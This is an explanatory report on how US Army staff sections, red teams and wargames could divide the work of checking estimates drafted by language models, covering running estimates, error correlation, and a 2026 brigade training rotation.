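# Dividing the checking of AI-drafted military estimates among staff sections, red teams and wargames

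## How staffs produce estimates and what it costs to check them

A military estimate is an assessment of a situation that officers write to help a commander decide what to do. It may cover where the enemy is and what it could do next, how much fuel a force has, or how long a column needs to reach a river. Some US staffs now draft estimates with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and somebody has to find the errors before a commander acts on the drafts. Headquarters might divide this work among three existing practices: each staff section keeps its own estimate current, an outside group may challenge the plan, and the staff plays the plan through against an imagined enemy. These practices may not catch a model's errors, especially when every section uses the same model.

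### The staff and its sections

A commander's staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, work out plans and turn the commander's decisions into orders. According to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), commanders formed modern staffs by gathering expert advisors, because moving huge armies across continents and making good use of engineers and artillery took more specialist knowledge than they had themselves.

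The staff divides into numbered sections. In a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, the S1 handles personnel, the S2 intelligence, the S3 operations and the S4 logistics. Divisions and corps use the letter G for the same sections, and joint headquarters use J, according to USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*. Section heads are not commanders, but a commander can authorize them to issue orders in the commander's name.

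The Army also sorts military tasks into six warfighting functions: movement and maneuver, intelligence, fires (artillery and other attack from a distance), sustainment (supply, transport and medical care), protection, and command and control. These functions overlap with the staff sections but don't match them exactly. In one brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, one captain was both the engineer officer and the chief of protection, so a draft on either subject would probably have gone to that captain.

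### Where estimates enter the planning process

Army staffs turn a mission into an order by the military decision-making process, or MDMP. The Department of the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives it seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above, and the staff gathers what it needs to start planning.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out tasks, facts, assumptions, constraints and risks.
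3. Course of action development. The staff builds candidate plans, each of which is a "course of action."
4. Course of action analysis. The staff wargames the candidates.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs them against one another.
6. Course of action approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run it.

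A running estimate is a staff section's assessment of the situation in its own field, with facts, assumptions, conclusions and recommendations. Much of it comes from mission analysis, but the section keeps updating it through the later planning steps and after the order goes out.

An error in an estimate can therefore carry into later planning steps. Course of action development begins with a judgment of relative combat power, meaning how strong each side is at the places that matter. The Dupuy Institute, a research organization that studies past combat, has pointed out that this judgment also weighs heavily in deciding who wins the exchanges in a wargame. If the intelligence section's draft has the wrong number of enemy tanks at step two, the staff may build a plan around that number at step three and then test the plan against the same number at step four.

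Staffs are short of time throughout planning. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters may use only a third of the available time for its own planning, including any checking, and must leave the rest to its subordinate units.

A wargame tests a course of action turn by turn against enemy reactions. Appleget, Kline and Burks, in *Revamping Wargaming Education for the U.S. Department of Defense*, describe it as practice in making decisions "against an active, thinking adversary." Adjudication means deciding the outcome of each turn. A red team is a group outside the planning team that challenges the plan's assumptions and logic. A red cell plays the enemy, for instance in a wargame, and can do that very well without questioning whether the friendly side's assumptions are sound.

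### Drafting with a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It generates its answer to a prompt one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. An officer who wants a sustainment estimate gives the model the higher headquarters' order, some reports and an instruction about format, and gets back several pages in that format.

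Many systems use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. When the Department of War (the name the Defense Department has used since a 2025 executive order) launched its AI platform, it said that retrieval and a check against Google Search make the output reliable and "dramatically" reduce the risk of made-up content.

Retrieval can help, but a false sentence still reads like a true one, and a wrong figure appears in the correct column with the correct units. Three officers who used AI tools at a brigade's training rotation in 2026 call this "hidden confidence" in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. Among other errors, they found control measures (the named lines and points that coordinate units on a map) that sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order.

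The drafts come quickly. At that rotation, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a first-draft brigade order. According to congressional testimony that SecureWorld (2026) reported, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Pentagon's platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, work that traditionally takes a larger staff six to nine months.

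Figures like these probably overstate the time saved. An officer who writes an estimate by hand has to look up the road, the fuel state and the enemy's last known position, so some checking happens during the writing. With a model's draft, the checker may be the first person to look anything up. The brigade's officers do not report how many hours their section chiefs spent on checking, and there seems to be no public measurement of how much work it takes to check a machine-drafted estimate.

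### Verification cost

Verification cost is the time, expertise and access to sources needed to check whether a drafted claim is right. For example, a drafted sustainment estimate might include the claim that fuel trucks will cover the 60 kilometers to a forward refueling point in three hours.

Part of the check is to calculate the speed the claim implies, 20 kilometers an hour, and compare it with the movement rates in the Army's staff guide, which also lists other planning factors for each warfighting function. This takes minutes, but an estimate may contain dozens of such claims.

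Checkers need expertise to ask the questions that the table does not prompt. An experienced logistics officer would ask whether the rate holds for loaded trucks on a dirt track at night, and whether three hours is when the first truck arrives or the last. A newcomer could do the division correctly and pass the claim. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* describes a similar case. Army doctrine writers were developing a test on doctrine, and the AI tool drew on an outdated manual. The Army acknowledged that the error was caught only because the person creating the test was an expert on the topic.

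The fuel claim is also a cross-section claim, meaning that its truth depends on what two or more sections know. The engineers hold the reconnaissance report needed to judge whether the bridge will still bear the trucks, perhaps on a network that the logistics officer cannot open, and the intelligence section has to assess whether enemy artillery can reach the road. Without these sources, the logistics officer cannot fully check the claim, however much time or skill they have. They could check everything in the S4's own files and still approve a convoy that never arrives.

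Software can make some of this checking easier. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT has a search function that supplies detailed citations, according to a person familiar with the work at OpenAI cited in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. A citation spares the checker from searching for the source. It does much less to reduce the need for expertise, because an accurate citation can lead to a manual that the Army has since replaced.

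Some claims can't be checked by looking them up. The Dupuy Institute noted that an earlier edition of US doctrine contained no formal method for estimating combat power and left it largely to judgment. To check a drafted sentence about relative strength, a second officer has to form an independent judgment and compare it with the draft, which is close to doing the work again.

Staffs have a partial remedy when the author is human. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by four members of the Army's Mission Command Training Program, recommends that sections brief their conclusions first but be ready to "show their work" so that others can verify the analysis. An officer who did the calculation can produce it. A model can also produce a calculation on request, but it generates that text anew, and the original figure may have got into the draft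 some other way. A checker can still follow the new calculation line by line and test it against the sources, but cannot use it in place of them.

### Divided and repeated checking

A headquarters with two or more checkers can use divided checking, in which each claim goes to only one of them, or repeated checking, in which several examine the same claim.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between checking time and missed errors. A draft contains 60 claims, ten of them false. Each claim takes six minutes to check, and each checker misses one false claim in five.

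| Arrangement | Hours until finished | Person-hours | False claims left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Two checkers, divided | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Two checkers, repeated, error correlation 0 | 6 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Two checkers, repeated, error correlation 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Two checkers, repeated, error correlation 1 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

Dividing the work between two checkers halves the wait but leaves as many errors as before. Having both check every item doubles the labor, and the benefit depends on error correlation, which is how far the two tend to be wrong on the same items. A false claim that both accept is a shared error. If each checker misses a false claim with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then both miss it with probability *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). At *r* = 0 that is *m*², or one in 25 if *m* is one in five. At *r* = 1 it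 is *m*, so the second checker's six hours of work catch no additional false claims.

The table makes repeated checking look better than it is, because it assumes that both checkers are equally skilled. In a real staff, divided checking can send the fuel claims to the logistics officer and the artillery claims to the fires officer, and each should miss fewer errors in their own field than a generalist would. The second reader in a repeated check is often less expert than the first. But a claim like the one about the fuel convoy doesn't belong to any single section, so a strict division can leave part of it unchecked.

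The Army has little policy on how to check AI drafts. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers, told them that "humans will review every line" of what a model produces. He promised one check but left open whether a second person should look, and at which lines.

Sharing an AI model can make errors more correlated in at least two ways. If the intelligence and fires sections both draft with the same model, the same false figure may appear in both estimates, and an officer who compares them will find that they agree. If the checkers also consult that model, they can miss the same errors it does. Measuring how strongly the errors of different models are correlated first requires knowing which models staffs have.

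### The models that US staffs can use

Most public information concerns GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. It opened on December 9, 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini. By February 2026, the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps had all made it their preferred platform for generative AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. ChatGPT Mil began with a model called GPT-5.4 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Terra was due to follow soon. As far as public announcements show, users still choose among those three product lines in late 2026. The platform had more than 2 million users in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

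Anthropic's Claude was supposed to be a fourth. The company insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that this was illegal, but no one has announced since then that Claude will join the platform.

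The platform is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of War lists planning among the uses of ChatGPT Mil, but according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), officials said they do not want the platform's models used for combat. Estimates for a real operation would normally sit on classified networks, where much less is publicly known about AI use. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on those networks. The companies are Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (the parent of xAI), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. The announcement, Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not identify the models that any headquarters uses. Two months later, Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had not told Congress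 or the public how the military uses these tools.

No public source establishes whether the sections of one headquarters tend to use the same model or different ones. For almost nine months, GenAI.mil offered only Gemini, so any two sections drafting on the platform used the same model. Since the end of August, users have been able to choose among models, with no single default. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the department's own news service, Lopez describes the benefit as the chance to get "a first, second and third opinion." If staffs did this, it would amount to repeated checking.

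Staff sections may well not use different models. The defense official who spoke to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and expected people to pick a model by task. But every section that drafts an estimate has roughly the same task, so choosing by task could put them all on the same model. Shared templates would have the same effect. ChatGPT Mil lets users build custom versions and Grok has reusable "playbooks," so once a headquarters has built its estimate format in one product, its sections have a good reason to keep using it. This is a guess about behavior. A survey of a few dozen headquarters could overturn it, but none appears to be public.

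## Running estimates as a check: what observers saw at Army exercises

Each staff section should be able to check an AI-drafted estimate against its own running estimate, whichever model produced the draft. Army doctrine expects sections to keep their running estimates current throughout an operation, so these should exist before anyone prompts a model. But observers at the Army's large staff exercises have found that running estimates are often incomplete or full of figures that nobody has analyzed.

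### What doctrine asks for

ADP 5-0 (2019), the Army publication on how headquarters run operations, defines a running estimate as a "continuous assessment of the current situation." A staff section uses it to judge whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether planned future operations are "supportable." In making the second judgment, the section is already checking the plan, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

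Field Manual (FM) 5-0, the Army's planning manual, lists what an estimate should contain. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, reproduce the list from the 2022 edition (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations):

- facts
- assumptions
- friendly force status, including the location, activity and combat power of subordinate units down to two echelons below
- enemy activities and capabilities
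- civil considerations
- conclusions and recommendations, with the associated risk

For a brigade, two echelons down means companies. A fact is verified information. An assumption is something the staff can't yet confirm but needs to continue planning, and the section that makes one is supposed to find out whether it is true. A model's draft can easily blur this distinction, because assumed and verified figures look the same on the page.

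The Company Leader's guide for officers reduces the whole exercise to an inequality:

friendly capability ± effects of the environment − enemy capability ≥ mission requirements

The terms have no common unit, so nobody can calculate it as it stands. But it shows why so many of a plan's claims are cross-section claims, because the terms draw on what different sections know.

The 2022 edition of FM 6-0, the manual on staff organization, warns that failing to maintain estimates may lead to flawed plans or bad decisions. The 2014 edition, still online, has a chapter on running estimates. The Army has since moved its main planning material to FM 5-0, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. A headquarters writing its own checklist should start from the newer edition of FM 5-0, published in November 2024.

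### Comparing a draft with the estimates

A headquarters could use its estimates to check a machine's draft like this:

1. Before anyone runs the model, each section updates its estimate from its own reports and saves a dated copy.
2. The planners generate the draft without giving the model those estimates.
3. One officer lists the draft's factual claims and marks which sections' knowledge bears on each.
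4. Each section compares those claims with its saved copy, and records whether the estimate supports the claim, contradicts it or has nothing on it.
5. The sections meet. Where there is a contradiction, they go back to the underlying reports to find out which side is wrong. Where no estimate covers a claim, they treat it as an assumption and send someone to find out.

Checking would be divided, with most claims going to a single staff section. A claim that spans sections would go to several, and each would test a different condition that must hold for the claim to be true.

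Suppose an AI-drafted plan sends an armored battalion to a river 48 kilometers away. The battalion leaves at 0400, advances at 6 kilometers an hour and arrives at noon, when the artillery is due to fire on the far bank. The draft gives the rate of advance as if it were a fact. Three sections compare it with their estimates (all the numbers are invented):

| Estimate | Where its information came from | What the section knows | Result |
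|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainment | Fuel reports from the companies, previous evening | Tanks are 70% full, and a full tank lasts 9 hours on the move | Contradicts the draft: fuel for 6.3 hours, or about 38 km |
| Engineer | A patrol's report on a bridge 20 km along the road | The bridge cannot bear tanks, and the bypass adds 12 km | Contradicts the draft: 60 km takes 10 hours, so arrival is at 1400 |
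| Intelligence | Drone flights along the road, previous evening | No enemy positions or obstacles seen | Supports 6 km an hour on the road |

The two problems are harder to fix together than they look separately. The logistics officer would fill the tanks before 0400, which gives nine hours of fuel for an eight-hour move. The engineer would ask the artillery to wait until 1400. But the move now takes ten hours, so the tanks would run out of fuel 6 kilometers short of the river. The battalion therefore has to refuel on the way, and the fuel trucks have to take the bypass too. The intelligence section's support for the move also no longer holds, because the drones flew over the road and nobody has looked at the bypass.

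None of the three estimates contained this result. The officers would find it only by comparing their estimates with one another as well as with the draft, so the procedure ends in a meeting.

The check also depends on what the companies report. The U.S. Army's *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, an article on logistics status reports, warns that simple color codes make it harder to forecast resupply accurately. If the companies had reported their fuel as "amber," the logistics officer could not have calculated the 38 kilometers, and the draft might well have passed.

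The problem is easy to fix at this stage. *Planning*, a U.S. Army article on preventable problems, describes how gaps become steadily harder to fix as a plan moves from the course of action briefing to the rehearsal and then into execution. A staff that finds the bridge problem before it writes the order can change the timetable, but if a battalion finds it at kilometer 20, a column of tanks is already stopped on the road.

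### Why the estimates have to come first

The comparison catches the false arrival time because the staff received the fuel and bridge reports independently of the draft. Suppose instead that the logistics officer reads the draft first and uses its distance and speed as planning figures. The officer calculates that the move needs eight hours of fuel, arranges to fill the tanks and marks the plan as supportable. The sustainment estimate then agrees with the draft only because it uses the draft's distance.

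A running estimate and an AI draft can share an error even if neither was copied from the other. If the intelligence officer's information about the road came from the same summary that the planners pasted into the prompt, treating the officer's agreement as confirmation counts one report twice. An officer who has already read "noon" in the draft may also interpret an ambiguous bridge report as consistent with that time.

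Some current advice and practice would make this independence harder to keep. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, published by From the Green Notebook, suggests asking a model to outline the mission analysis brief before the first planning session. Sections that follow this advice may see the model's version of the situation before they have finished their own. In a planning trial described in Small Wars Journal, officers added the warfighting functions' running estimates to the data that an AI agent drew on.

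Giving the model the estimates probably produces a better draft, since it might then have used the bridge report. But when a draft agrees with estimates the model was given, the agreement mainly shows that the model copied them correctly. A headquarters therefore has to choose between a better draft and a better check. It could compromise by giving the model only some sections' estimates, but the draft would then be weaker in the fields the other estimates cover.

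If one agent writes every section's estimate, as in some staff college work, comparing them loses most of its value. Using AI to keep the sections' products consistent could do similar damage. The brigade whose officers wrote for the Modern War Institute also used AI this way, which saves tedious work, and its section chiefs did catch errors in AI drafts. But if software changes the engineer's 60 kilometers to match the logistics officer's 48, it removes the disagreement that would have led somebody to the bridge.

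The staff sections' estimates also become less independent of the machine drafts as an operation goes on. Once the commander approves a plan, the sections write their estimates around it, because their job is now to judge progress toward its goals. New reports from the field can still contradict the next machine draft, but the sections' conclusions and the draft are now based on the same plan.

### What the observers found

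The Mission Command Training Program sends experienced officers to watch and coach corps and division staffs at Warfighter exercises, ten-day events in which the fighting is simulated. Villanueva, Harrell, Farese and Hammond, who all worked for the program, described what observers had seen at several of these exercises. The Center for Army Lessons Learned published their paper in August 2024, and Small Wars Journal republished it in December 2025.

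Villanueva and colleagues report that commanders frequently left meetings without the knowledge they needed to make decisions, mostly because running estimates were insufficient or incomplete. Staffs often presented raw data, such as combat power percentages, vehicle counts or supply quantities, and believed this was what the commander needed. Under the usual schedule of meetings, sections updated their estimates only once or twice a day.

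If a section's estimate is incomplete, it may lack the information that would contradict a false claim. Raw data causes a problem that is harder to notice. "Fuel 70 percent" and "arrive at noon" can look consistent on a screen until someone converts the percentage into hours and the hours into kilometers.

An old estimate can lead the staff to miss errors in a draft or to see errors that aren't there. With two evenly spaced updates a day, an estimate is six hours old on average and can be almost twelve. A battalion that kept moving at 6 kilometers an hour would cover 72 kilometers in twelve hours. Planners can produce a new draft in much less time, so the draft may rest on newer reports than the estimate does. When the two disagree, the draft may be right, in which case the staff has spent scarce checking time on a false alarm.

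The paper uses "often" and "frequently" without counting headquarters or estimates, so it should not be read as a measurement. Observers whose job is to find weaknesses will also tend to report them. The observers who wrote the paper watched divisions and corps, so brigades may do better or worse, and no one was testing estimates against machine drafts. Still, these observers had seen a lot of staff work (Farese alone had taken part in, planned or observed more than 20 Warfighter exercises), and later reports describe related problems.

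By June 2026 the Center for Army Lessons Learned had listed no later paper devoted to running estimates, but two of its reports are relevant. One of them, *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025), covers four Warfighter exercises. Staffs in those exercises concentrated on maneuver and fires, and assumed that sustainment and protection planners would adapt their resources to the completed plan. In the river example, the logistics officer would get the timetable after everyone else had agreed on it. The observers also describe the data and complexity of running estimates as "overwhelming", so adding more data to an incomplete estimate is unlikely to help.

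The same report also found that after closed meetings between commanders, new guidance sometimes reached only the planning team, while the rest of the staff kept working from the old guidance. Those sections could carefully compare a draft with their estimates and still be checking it against an outdated mission.

Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, describes how divisions plan once the fighting has started. A small plans cell usually develops the course of action, and the whole staff may not give it enough time or scrutiny. It then tends to go to targeting without being wargamed. None of the cell's nine authorized posts is for a protection planner. If the cell drafted with an AI model, it might have nobody to question the draft's claims about protection.

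Harrell also thinks divisions could make better use of the handover from the plans cell to the future operations cell, which plans the next fight in detail, as a check. The new team can spot problems that the original planners miss "after days of admiring the same problem." Observers found that the plans cell typically just dropped digital files in a folder. Harrell recommends a face-to-face briefing over a map, which takes about fifteen minutes. For a machine's draft, the briefing seems worth the time, provided that the receiving team asks its questions before it opens the same model.

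### Conclusions for the commander, working for the checker

Villanueva and colleagues blame poor estimates partly on the templates and partly on people. The common templates begin with facts, assumptions and constraints and put conclusions at the end, where they become an afterthought. Junior staff members may not know the context of the operation, commanders may be unable or unwilling to say what they need to know, and both may fail to foresee what they will need later. A language model could fill in every box of the template, including the conclusions, without solving any of these problems among staff and commanders.

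Their remedy is one consolidated estimate for the whole staff, arranged by phase or critical event. It puts assessments, conclusions and recommendations first, and compares the current state of the operation with the planned end state. The staff shows it on a screen next to the map, and a representative of each warfighting function briefs in turn. Sections update it constantly, regardless of the meeting schedule, and units without a working network pass it around on paper.

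This format should help with claims that draw on more than one section, because somebody is more likely to connect "tanks need refueling after nine hours" with "the bypass makes it a ten-hour move" if both appear on the same page. But sections that see one another's entries can also settle on the same wrong figure before anyone compares it with the draft. The dated copies from before the draft would at least show who changed what.

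The authors advise sections to brief the conclusion and keep the working ready. For example, if the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs to hear "nine" and can ask for the other numbers. The Company Leader's guide warns that briefers lose the audience when they go through the analysis, but that listeners have no reason to trust a conclusion given alone. It recommends briefing from a map and a timeline so that listeners can reach the conclusion themselves.

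Leading with the conclusion makes sense for a commander with ten minutes, but someone checking a machine's draft needs the numbers behind it far more often, even when the conclusions match. A draft that has 48 kilometers at 6 kilometers an hour and an estimate that has 64 kilometers at 8 both give eight hours and a noon arrival. A checker who compares only arrival times will pass the draft without noticing that the distances and speeds differ.

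So a section that wants its estimate to work as a check has to record the figures behind each conclusion, the report each figure came from and the time of that report. These records don't need to appear in the briefing. Keeping them takes time, and staffs that manage only one or two updates a day would probably drop this step first.

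## A brigade's 2026 training rotation: section chiefs as checkers

In April 2026, the US Army's 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, trained against Geronimo, the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade's staff drafted much of its planning paperwork with AI, and its section chiefs found errors in the drafts. This is the strongest public case for leaving the checking to a headquarters' existing sections.

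Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), captains on the brigade staff, describe the planning in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, which the Modern War Institute published the same month. Col. Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, gave reporters his account on June 25, and Wright (2026) provides the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. Nobody from outside the brigade seems to have published an assessment of its AI drafts.

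### The bots and the other tools

Bell's staff had spent the previous year working AI into its planning. He said every warfighting function had built its own chatbot for its section's work, naming the S1, S2, S3 and S4. He did not mention fires or protection, so those sections may not have had one. Bell said the staff "trained" the models on Army, joint and division doctrine and on its own products and formats. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes the staff feeding doctrine into language models. That is probably more accurate, since a staff officer can load documents into an existing model but is unlikely to have retrained one.

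The planners also had separate tools for transcription, drafting orders and mission analysis. Neither account names the underlying models, though Bell referred to the generative AI platforms of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense. If all four bots ran on the same model, they could have made the same mistakes despite having different documents.

The intelligence section's bot had the most material to process. In ten days of fighting, drone sensors generated more than 25,000 spot reports (short notices of something seen). One person would need almost 21 hours to read a day's 2,500 reports at 30 seconds each, so the intelligence officers must have relied on the bot for most of them. When they checked a drafted order against what they knew about the enemy, some of that knowledge had therefore already come through a model. They could open the reports behind a disputed claim, but they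 had little chance of noticing a report that the bot had wrongly left out.

### Five uses, and one the staff avoided

Lajeunesse and colleagues valued AI most for five jobs:

- Reading the division's order when it arrived. A tool pulled out the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines, and officers then interpreted and validated the list.
- Drafting the mission analysis. The operations officer went into the briefing with a working product instead of a folder of marked-up notes.
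- Turning speech into an order. This was the plans officer's 20-minute talk at the map, with the intelligence and fire support officers adding detail where the plan touched their fields.
- Drafting and updating the products that follow from a plan, such as timelines and synchronization tools, which show what each unit does when. One change to the plan can alter all of them.
- Asking questions. The brigade's executive officer, who is second in command, had a tool write pointed questions for the staff and took them into the synchronization meeting. One was what happens to the plan for fires if the main attack breaches 30 minutes early.

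Questions take much less work to check than orders, and a bad one wastes only a minute of a meeting. A false arrival time in an order can put a company under its own side's artillery fire. The question about the early breach also made two sections compare what they knew, which is how staffs find errors in claims that involve more than one section.

The brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action, and its officers give different reasons. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." The captains argue that deciding where to mass forces and how much risk to accept at this stage takes tactical imagination, a feel for terrain and a sense of the commander's appetite for risk. They also kept AI away from the commander's intent, the authorization of fires and the signing of orders because, in their view, command responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

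Bell's reason could stop applying as models improve, but the captains' argument about responsibility would still hold. Neither account describes a test in which officers compared a model's course of action with their own. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* notes that many AI experts, and some in the military, promote courses of action as a key use for AI, so other headquarters may well choose differently. Bell's staff did use AI to look for weaknesses in courses of action that people had written.

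This choice probably made the checking easier, although the captains do not say so. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer had built the plan by hand at a map, and the intelligence and fires officers had then helped talk it through, so they could all compare the draft with a plan they already knew. If the draft reversed two lines on the map, the plans officer would remember the right order. A section chief who receives an estimate that a model wrote from a pile of documents has no remembered plan to compare it with.

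### The errors, and who could catch them

The captains list four kinds of error: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures, and time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A phase line is a named line on the map that units report crossing or wait at for permission to continue. The captains credit "section chiefs" in general with catching the errors and do not say who caught which.

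Army practice gives some idea of who could have. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014, since replaced) divides an order into separate annexes that include task organization (which units belong to whom), intelligence, operations, fires, protection, sustainment and engineers. It also lists the staff officer responsible for each attachment. The matches below are inferences from that division of labor.

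| Error | Section best placed to catch it | What it would compare the draft with |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | Operations for a friendly unit, intelligence for an enemy one | The task organization, or the record of known enemy units |
| Inverted phase lines | Operations, and fires if the artillery shifts its fire by phase line | The map with the plan drawn on it |
| Invented control measure | Fires for a line that restricts artillery, engineers for an obstacle, operations for most others | The division's order and map graphics |
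| Time wrong by 30 to 60 minutes | Operations, with the engineers for the route and sustainment for refueling stops | Distance, movement rate, road condition and fuel |

An invented name is the easiest of these to look for, because a clerk or a simple program can search the division's order for every name in the draft. But the brigade also creates its own control measures, which won't be in that order. A missing name is therefore a reason to ask the plans officer, who should know whether anyone in the room came up with it.

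Wrong times are harder to spot. Suppose the fuel trucks actually need three hours to cover their 60 kilometers, an average of 20 kilometers an hour. A draft that gives two and a half hours implies 24 kilometers an hour, and one that gives three and a half implies about 17. All three speeds could be reasonable on a poor road, so the operations section needs the engineers to tell it what this road is like.

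### Why the chiefs caught them

The captains' explanation is that the section chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated. They attribute this to "training and discipline, not luck." This is plausible, and the captains watched it happen, but they were judging their own staff and could not compare it with a less disciplined one.

Other conditions also helped. The 101st has been the Army's lead experimental unit for air assault for three years, so its officers knew they were trying something new and that others would ask about it. People tend to watch a new tool closely, but may stop after many drafts without errors. The captains warn that the tools ran in a connected, unclassified setting where the enemy was not trying to cut off access to the software.

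Bell's approach to training may matter more in the long run. In the brigade's live-fire exercises, soldiers did the first runs without digital systems and got them back only afterward. The captains also advise staffs to rehearse planning without AI, in case the connection fails. Such rehearsals should help with checking too, because an officer who has recently worked out a march table by hand is more likely to notice a wrong one.

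### What the brigade did not count

A list of the errors that the chiefs caught doesn't show how many they missed. The captains give no totals for claims checked, errors found or hours spent, and no error rate for orders that officers write by hand. They found the AI tool less error-prone than manual scanning at extracting tasks from the division's order, but they published no figures for that either.

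Bell reported that the brigade's defense held against three chemical attacks and an attempted robotic breach, and that one battalion moved more than 17 kilometers around Geronimo undetected. These results don't show whether the brigade's orders contained errors, because battalion staffs correct some mistakes on their own and others never matter.

A training center could measure missed errors with fairly little effort. Its coaches could plant ten false claims in a draft that no unit will execute and count how many the sections find. They could also have two officers separately check the same draft, with nothing planted in it. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second officer found half of the first one's errors, so if the two work independently, the second officer's 10 errors are probably about half of the total. That suggests 20 errors, of which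 the two found 16 and missed four. If both tend to overlook the same things, the true number of missed errors is higher.

Even the published times are rough. The captains write that the brigade got a complete warning order to its battalions within one hour of receiving the division's order. (A warning order is an early notice that lets subordinate units begin preparing.) Bell said it took under half an hour. Both can be true, since under half an hour is also within an hour, and Bell may have been describing the best case or only the drafting. Breaking Defense also reports the half-hour figure, but it comes from Bell's press call, so it isn't independent support.

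If a claim takes five minutes to check, one officer who does nothing else can check 12 claims in an hour, or six in half an hour. A warning order that goes out in 25 minutes has probably had little more than a quick read.

The full orders left more time for checking. The brigade produced three, each in roughly 23 hours. For one of them, the plans officer started talking in the twelfth hour, and the first draft was ready 50 minutes later. If that order took as long as the others, the staff had about ten hours left for checking, corrections and any other remaining work.

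### Named validators

Lajeunesse and colleagues want brigades to set up a single source of truth, version control, and "named validators by product class" before adopting AI. A named validator is the person who must approve every product of one kind. They do not list the classes, but the fires officer might approve every target list and the logistics officer every sustainment annex. They think AI leaves a brigade worse off if it lacks these safeguards.

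Naming one checker should help because people often put in less effort when several of them check the same thing. The drafter would also know whom to ask. The Army would not have to invent much, because its manual already assigns a responsible officer to each part of an order.

Version control matters because AI makes it easy to change everything at once. Suppose the logistics officer approves the sustainment annex at 1400. At 1500 the planners move the attack forward by an hour, and the tool updates every timeline and matrix. The annex still carries the logistics officer's approval, but nobody has checked whether the trucks can arrive an hour earlier. Each approval should apply to only one version, and the software should show the validator which claims have changed since that version.

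Assigning validators by product class works less well for claims that involve more than one staff section. For example, the logistics officer approves a fuel convoy's arrival time because it appears in the sustainment annex, but the engineers are the ones who know about the bridge on the convoy's route.

### Who owns the claims between sections

For example, an order might contain 120 claims, with each check taking five minutes. Ninety of the claims fall within one section's field. The other 30 are cross-section claims, which two sections must check because each knows about a different condition. The order therefore needs 150 checks, which take 12.5 hours of staff time.

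One officer checking all 120 claims once would need 10 hours, all the time the brigade had left after its first draft. With six sections, the 90 simple claims need one check each and the 30 cross-section claims need two, for a total of 150 checks, or 12.5 person-hours. If the sections work in parallel and share the load equally, they finish in 2 hours and 5 minutes. The total effort rises by a quarter, but the order is ready almost eight hours sooner.

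Suppose 12 of the 120 claims are false, spread evenly, so that three are cross-section claims. A section catches a false claim four times in five if it knows about the condition that fails. Each false cross-section claim fails on only one of its two conditions, and either is equally likely to be the one that fails.

| How six sections handle the 30 cross-section claims | Person-hours | Time until finished | False claims left, on average |
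|---|---|---|---|
| Both sections check each claim | 12.5 | 2 h 5 min | 2.4 |
| Only one of the two checks each claim | 10 | 1 h 40 min | 3.6 |
| Nobody checks them | 7.5 | 1 h 15 min | 4.8 |

If nobody is responsible for checking the 30 claims, twice as many errors get through. The logistics officer assumes the engineers looked at the convoy's route, but the engineers never open the sustainment annex. The staff is unlikely to notice, because it finishes 50 minutes early and every section can truthfully say it checked everything in its own field.

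An owner makes sure that the two sections have answered and that their answers fit together, but does not have to repeat both checks. At two minutes a claim, this adds one person-hour for the 30 claims. Six section chiefs who own five claims each would each need ten more minutes. If the executive officer owns all 30 and starts when the sections are done, this delays the order by another hour, but one person sees every place where the sections' fields meet. The hour seems worth it for a full order, though a warning order can't wait that long.

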